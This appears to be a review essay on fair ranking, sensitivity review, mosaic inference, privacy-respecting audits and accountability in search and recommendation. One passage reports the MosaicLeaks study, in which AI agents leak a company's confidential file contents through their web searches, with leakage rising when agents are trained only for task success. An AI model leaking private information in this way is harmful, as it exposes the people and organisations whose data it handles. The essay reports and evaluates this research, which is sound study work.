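The organisers of the 2019 TREC Fair Ranking Track revealed the groups only after teams had submitted their results. Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*, report that the order of the systems by unfairness depended on how the groups were defined. Shuffling the abstracts at random scored well on fairness but worst on relevance. The organisers had also inferred relevance from clicks, although searchers may click on famous names, which is the bias the track was meant to counteract.

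Attention fell much faster down the ranking in the track's model than under the logarithmic weights. The model assumed that readers continue to the next result at most half the time, and less often after a relevant one. Under its 2019 settings, group A in the four-item example would get about 96% of the exposure instead of 64%. How unfair a ranking looks therefore depends heavily on the assumption about how people read.

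In *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021) report that six teams took part and that the best results came from systems that used outside data and varied their rankings between repeats of the same query.

To define a fair mix of Wikipedia articles, the organisers averaged the mix among relevant articles with the distribution of the world's population for location, and with an equal split for gender. Using the existing mix alone would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, and requiring equal exposure would have ignored real differences in relevance. The fairness score, AWRF, is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution of exposure is from the target. For single rankings, the final score multiplies AWRF by nDCG, a standard relevance score that gives most weight to the top places.

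Results differed sharply between 2021 and 2022. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* by Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) reports that one team's fairness-aware system scored 0.83 on AWRF, against 0.66 for its relevance-only system, while relevance, measured by nDCG, hardly fell (0.207 against 0.212). *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* by Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) reports that a relevance-only system tied for second place overall and that no system had a higher AWRF. The winner was less fair but more relevant, and it could still place first because the overall score multiplies fairness by relevance.

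One likely reason is that combining nine categories produced over eleven million groups, far too many for any single list to balance. Systems could do more when allowed 100 different rankings per query. The best system then deviated from ideal exposure by 1.12, about half the relevance-only system's 2.22.

### Language models as rankers and recommenders

In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) used the 2022 Wikipedia data to test six language models that reorder search results. Three of the models write out their reasoning first. Relevance varied widely, but AWRF for the top ten stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, with or without reasoning. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the fairness of the ranking they start from. The prompts never mentioned fairness, so the result does not show whether the models could make rankings fairer if asked.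 The measure may also be too coarse to show differences, since ten articles cannot reflect millions of combined groups however a model orders them.

The initial ranking matters even when users never see it. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) reports that in systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer, the balance of groups in the answers closely followed how much exposure each group got in retrieval.

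*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* by Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) reports that asking language models for fairness to users had mixed effects. Three small models recommended jobs and news based on a person's history. The prompt referred to that person as "this user", or by a pronoun or a role such as "a senior citizen". The researchers measured how much each wording changed the recommendations, and whether it changed them more for some groups than for others.

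Telling Llama 3.1 to reflect on possible biases cut the unevenness between age groups in job recommendations by 74%. But with Gemma 2, all three fairness prompts nearly tripled the gap between pronouns, from 0.061 to at least 0.167. Some prompts over-corrected, producing mainly news about women. Rotar and colleagues note that their measure can give good scores for the wrong reason. For news, the age groups scored as almost equal because mentioning any age changed nearly all the recommendations. *FAIDER* (2026) points out that similar recommendations may not benefit different users equally, so even identical lists need not be fair.

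### What the measurements are for

Bhaskar Mitra of Microsoft Research argues that the field has concentrated too much on repairs of this kind. In *Search and Society* (2024), he wants researchers to say openly what kind of society their systems should serve, and to work this out with other disciplines and with activists. Society's needs would come first, then those of users and producers, and the system owner's last. He thinks some technologies should be dismantled rather than made fairer. Mitra also finds little public evidence that companies use the research on fair ranking, and few studies based on real search logs.

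His objection to treating political balance as a fairness problem applies to the workshop's example of the parties. Giving both ends of a political spectrum equal exposure means treating them as equal in merit, which he calls "algorithmic bothsidism". The objection is strong for searches about disputed facts but weaker for a page that just lists the candidates in an election, where voters are supposed to judge the merits themselves.

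Mitra does not want less research on fairness, and defenders of measurement can accept much of his case. They can reply that stating an aim does not show whether a system meets it, and that a metric can make a value judgement explicit, as TREC's target for Wikipedia did. At least one company, Google, tested such a method on a live product, but it did not identify the product or the subgroup, which supports Mitra's complaint about secrecy.

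Measurement can also give outsiders evidence about a company that discloses little. Aldo Lipani and Emine Yilmaz, who co-wrote the report, studied the row of portraits that Google displayed for searches such as "list of philosophers". *Towards More Accountable Search Engines* (Lipani, Piroi and Yilmaz, 2021) compared the top ten portraits for each of more than 450 professions with the people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Women's share of the portraits was on average about four percentage points lower than their share in Wikidata, with large errors in both directions. For announcers, Google showed no women, although a proportionate number would have been five. For archivists, it showed nine, although a proportionate number would have been one.

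They measured bias against Wikidata, in which men dominate many professions. A row of portraits for one of those professions could match Wikidata exactly, count as unbiased, and still show mostly men. Before researchers choose a metric, Mitra wants them to answer questions such as whether a search engine should aim for that result.

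## Confidentiality, harm and accountability

Lipani, Piroi and Yilmaz could check Google's portraits because Wikidata is public, but most of what people write at work is private. Emails, internal reports and recorded meetings mix useful information with secrets, and search engines usually let any user find anything in their index. Organisations therefore keep such collections closed, or pay reviewers to read every document before release. The workshop's group on information leakage wanted search systems that could handle collections containing both useful information and secrets.

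The group considered only confidential information in the documents being searched. Olteanu and colleagues explicitly excluded logs of user activity, although these logs were the main concern in their definition of confidentiality. The chapter is useful to an archive that wants to open its files, but not to a company that stores years of customer queries.

### Three ways to search among secrets

An archive can protect sensitive documents either before or after a search. In the first approach, reviewers read the whole collection, and the search engine indexes only what they release. Searches are then quick, but the reviewers spend much of their time on documents that nobody will ever request. In the second, a person or a classifier checks only the search results. This takes less reviewing, but a trusted intermediary has to run each search, and the requester has to wait if people do the checking.

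The third option is a single model that weighs relevance against sensitivity while it ranks. Sayed and Oard (2019), in *Jointly Modeling Relevance and Sensitivity for Search Among Sensitive Content*, presented this approach at the same SIGIR conference, and both also took part in the workshop. Sayed, Mallekav and Oard, in *Comparing Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of Sensitivity Classification*, explain the difference from filtering. A filter works on the output of a ranking model that has learned only about relevance. In the joint approach, the ranking model learns directly from a score that rewards relevant documents and penalises sensitive ones:

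Σ (gᵢ / dᵢ − cᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the usefulness of the document at rank i, dᵢ is a discount that grows down the list, and cᵢ is a penalty, which is zero for harmless documents. Researchers usually set the penalty for one sensitive document to the total a perfect ranking would earn, and then rescale the sum. With three relevant documents worth 1 point each, the perfect total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so one sensitive document cancels out an otherwise perfect list.

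Suppose a classifier gives a relevant email a 40% chance of being sensitive. A filter that removes everything above 50% keeps the email wherever it ranks. But the expected penalty for showing it is 0.4 × 2.13 = 0.85 points, which is less than the 1 point it adds in first place and more than the 0.63 it adds in second. A joint model can learn to show possibly sensitive documents only when they are among the most useful.

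Researchers long had little realistic data for testing such systems. In *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026) note that Sayed and Oard had used medical texts and treated some disease categories as if they were secret. McKechnie and colleagues' collection contains 150 queries and 129,821 emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Emails count as sensitive if they are personal. The table shows the average number of sensitive emails in the top ten results when a filter checks the results after the search.

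| Ranking method | No filter | Untrained language model as filter | Trained classifier as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| monoT5 (neural re-ranker) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| RankZephyr (language model) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The trained filter removed most of the sensitive emails with almost no loss of relevance, but the figures probably overstate how well it works. People had labelled only 1,702 emails. A T5 language model trained on those emails labelled the rest, and in testing, fewer than half of the emails it labelled sensitive were. The trained filter is also a T5 model and learned from labels of this kind, so it may have learned to reproduce the first model's errors, which the untrained model could not have done. McKechnie and colleagues did not test a joint model.

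### Reviewing government records

At least ninety countries have freedom-of-information laws, and officials have to check documents for sensitive information before releasing them. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019), one of the six workshop papers, describes how software can help now that governments produce far more emails and files than people can review unaided. A classifier predicts which documents in a batch are sensitive. A reviewer then judges each document and, for sensitive ones, records the kind of sensitivity, the passages affected and the reason. The classifier learns from these judgements before the next batch.

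Letting the classifier decide which emails to release would be risky. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 emails, of which 15,000 are sensitive. If the best classifier in the Enron tests had the same error rates on this archive, it would release about 3,600 sensitive emails and hold back about 7,500 harmless ones.

McDonald and colleagues show how all five pillars apply to a single task, though they report no new experiment. A classifier that has wrongly learned to link an ethnic group with terrorism could keep a disproportionate share of documents about that group closed. Because departments are legally accountable for what they release, the three researchers had favoured linear models, whose predictions they could trace to particular words. Neural networks may become more accurate, but they can memorise secrets from their training data, and a government may have to publish details of its system.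 What counts as secret also changes, as when the Brexit negotiations made some old remarks sensitive.

The reviewers also need protection, since an internal audit could use logs of their decisions to trace a bias to one person. A blackmailer who obtained the classifier could run it on archives that are already public and find secrets that reviewers missed.

Olteanu and colleagues expect that better protection would, "somewhat paradoxically", make more information searchable, which would benefit historians, journalists and social scientists. This argument is convincing for collections that stay closed because reviewing them is too expensive. It doesn't apply to documents that an institution withholds because they are embarrassing, and a good classifier might help the institution find them.

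### When harmless documents add up

Reviewers who judge documents one at a time can miss a secret that no single document contains. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) traces the history of this problem in American law. Intelligence services collect scattered facts that are worth little alone because the combination can be worth much more. Olteanu and colleagues, who cite Pozen, call the risk "mosaicing". Three documents from a company's files are enough to show it:

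| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Staff directory | Badge 4417 belongs to Anna Visser |
| Order list | Badge 4417 orders item K-20 every month |
| Supplier's catalogue | Item K-20 is a glucose sensor |

Together they suggest that Anna Visser has diabetes. The example follows a pattern in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), where each AI agent holds a harmless table, such as one linking ID numbers to names or one linking ID numbers to products.

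Withholding any one of the three documents prevents the inference, unless outsiders can get the same information elsewhere. But a reviewer with 1,000 documents would have to consider 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The workshop's group therefore described protection against inference as the greatest "stretch goal" on its list. Officials can also use the risk of inference to justify too much secrecy, by claiming that almost any harmless document could reveal something sensitive when combined with others.

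Language models that work with private documents have made the problem more pressing. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's internal files and the web. A second model tried to work out what the files contained from the agents' web searches alone. For instance, an agent might search for a retailer's growth in online traffic and then for something else connected with 15%, which suggests that the traffic grew by 15%.

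One small model leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks. Training it only to complete the tasks raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3% but also raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. Training that also penalised leaks cut leakage to 6.5%, with a success rate of 58.1%. The model still searched the web often but named the company in 17% of its searches instead of 43%. Instructing the original model to be careful reduced leakage only to 25.5%. The files were synthetic and the observer saw every search, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a company should expect. The comparison between training methods is more reliable, and the methods ranked in the same order under a different judging model.

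Here the agent is allowed to read the files, and the leak goes to whoever runs or monitors the search engine, so filtering the agent's results would not prevent it. The workshop's group had wanted to keep secrets from the search engine as well as from the searcher.

### Audits need the data that privacy restricts

To find out whether a job site shows women worse vacancies than it shows men, an auditor has to know which users are women. The site may have no record of users' gender, or may have promised not to use it. The workshop's group on data biases discussed this conflict between auditing and privacy.

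Collecting more data affects some groups differently from others, since a group can suffer from having too much data on record or too little. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of cancer patients. If hospitals collect more data on adults, a leak exposes more adults. If they collect less on children, to protect their privacy, decisions about children's treatment may be worse.

The group proposed research on how to store, share and use sensitive data safely, and on whether synthetic data can replace it. It also wanted training for students and researchers, closer collaboration with social scientists, and a research culture that supports people who work with such data instead of only punishing their mistakes. These proposals would make audits more careful but do not determine who may hold the data.

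The group on leakage had mentioned a technique that could help, called algorithm deposit, in which researchers send their program to the place where the data are kept and get back only the results. An auditor could use it to learn the average quality of the vacancies shown to women and to men without seeing anyone's record. But an average for a group with one member would reveal that person's data, and the leakage group warned that a program could covertly reveal facts through patterns in its results. The data holder would have to check the results before releasing them.

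### Harm, and why it is hard to measure

The group on harms proposed two research themes. The first is which harms search and recommendation cause and how to measure them. The second is what operators may ethically and legally do about those harms, including who decides and how much choice users keep. The group had in mind misinformation, manipulation of public opinion, technology addiction, and exposure to violence or pornography.

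At the workshop, "safety" meant resistance to manipulation and protection from harmful content. This is much narrower than its meaning in a lot of current writing about AI, where it refers to preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

Olteanu and colleagues also ask whether search results can be harmful but fair, or harmless but unfair. As an example of the first, suppose five clinics sell equally useless cancer cures, and a search engine rotates them so that each gets the same exposure. The search engine treats the clinics fairly and treats patients alike, but some patients may give up effective treatment.

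The second case depends on whose harm counts. If a site always lists one of two equally good wedding photographers first, couples lose nothing, but the other photographer loses work. The ranking is unfair either way, but it is harmless only if harm to searchers is all that counts, as in the workshop's definition of safety. It is hard to find a ranking that treats someone unfairly and harms nobody, so researchers who measure harm only among searchers will miss much of what fairness research is about.

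Even harm to searchers is difficult to measure. The effects can be delayed, so someone who reads false claims about a vaccine may fall ill years later, after seeing thousands of other pages. Researchers would have to follow people for a long time, and the group expected trouble finding suitable participants and getting consent for new uses of their data.

A pattern that suggests harm can have other causes. If heavy users of a health site are unusually anxious, the site may have worried them, or anxious people may search more. An experiment that showed different results to randomly chosen users could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers would have to show some people results they suspect are harmful. The same content can also affect people differently, as when an advertisement for nappies is harmless to most people but painful for a parent whose baby has just died.

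The group identified two other sets of people at risk. The first is people who appear in search results, whom a search engine may misrepresent in ways that could, in extreme cases, encourage violence against them. The second is content moderators and data annotators, who look at disturbing material so that others don't have to. Removing more of this material from search results can therefore increase the harm to moderators. Studying that harm is also risky, because employers who learn that the work affects one demographic group more than others might stop hiring from that group.

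### Accountability after the workshop

Only one part of the workshop's definition of accountability, the understanding of harm, got a chapter. That chapter mentions accountability mainly as a possible source of conflict with data protection law. It doesn't explain who should be accountable to whom, or what a job applicant should do after a recruiting site has wrongly ranked their profile low.

The European Union has since partly answered this for the largest services. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The assessment has to consider their ranking and recommendation algorithms and manipulation by outsiders. They then have to reduce the risks, pay for an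 independent audit every year and publish reports on the risks and the audit, though they may remove confidential information.

The Act thus requires work on auditing and manipulation, neither of which had its own group at the workshop. It also gives approved researchers a right to request internal data to study these risks, under conditions that protect confidentiality. This offers a legal way to reconcile audits with privacy, provided that the company has the data.

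In April 2023 the European Commission named the first services covered, including Google Search and Bing, so their fourth yearly risk assessment was due in 2026. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok and extended an earlier investigation of X's recommender systems.

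The Act provides only limited accountability. Companies write their own risk assessments and choose their auditors, and the law sets no numerical standard for an acceptable ranking. Access to redress is even less consistent. Users of most platforms can complain if the operator removes or demotes their posts for breaking the rules, but this procedure doesn't cover search engines or people whom an algorithm simply ranks low. A national job board or a hospital's internal search system is usually too small to fall under the special duties.

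### The field's priorities in 2025 and 2026

The Lorne meetings, which had supplied four of the workshop's five pillars, resumed in February 2025. *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne* (Trippas, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) records which topics the invitees thought important. Generative systems came first with 19 mentions, and ethics, fairness and social responsibility had 9. Responsible IR had fewer than 9 mentions in 2018, but the categories differ, so the increase may not mean much.

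When participants were asked what earlier meetings had predicted correctly, they mentioned fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency 10 times. They also thought the earlier reports had paid too little attention to the effects of search on society, such as fake news and election interference. One of the seven main chapters of the 2025 report is about societal and democratic values. It cites FACTS-IR as a framework for responsible research but describes a purely technical approach as insufficient. The chapter recommends that researchers state and debate the values behind their work, and design systems together with the people affected. It also acknowledges that doing so may rule out some effective methods and make papers harder to publish.

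Trippas and colleagues raise a new question of accountability in their chapter on AI agents, because agents may make mistakes when they make purchases or book appointments. They call for safety mechanisms and regulation to protect users. In the same passage, they describe the Digital Services Act as a law that can restrict the use of data and affect how systems are designed, but they do not discuss its audits or the access to data it offers researchers.

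The European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) has gone further in changing what it asks of researchers, introducing an IR-for-Good track in 2024 and making it part of the core programme in 2026. Anand, Urbano and colleagues (2026) report in *Report on the 48th European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR 2026)* that the track accepted 19 of 56 submissions, while the main track received 200 full papers. The organisers defined the track's purpose as research towards "more equitable, emancipatory, and sustainable futures" and acknowledge that this definition is provisional. Researchers with different politics may well disagree about what counts as emancipatory.

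The track's list of topics consists of outcomes, such as public health, disability justice and workers' rights. The organisers deliberately left out approaches such as transparency and interpretability. Papers on these subjects were still welcome, but their authors had to explain how the work would benefit society. The pillars in Paris, by contrast, mostly described properties that a system should have.

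The organisers also encouraged anyone proposing a new method to include a "theory of change", a section explaining what problem the work addresses, what has to be true for it to help, and what new harm it might do. The inventor of a better sensitivity classifier, for example, would name the kind of archive it could open, consider whether archivists would trust it, and discuss how blackmailers might use it. Anand and colleagues hope that later research will test these predictions.
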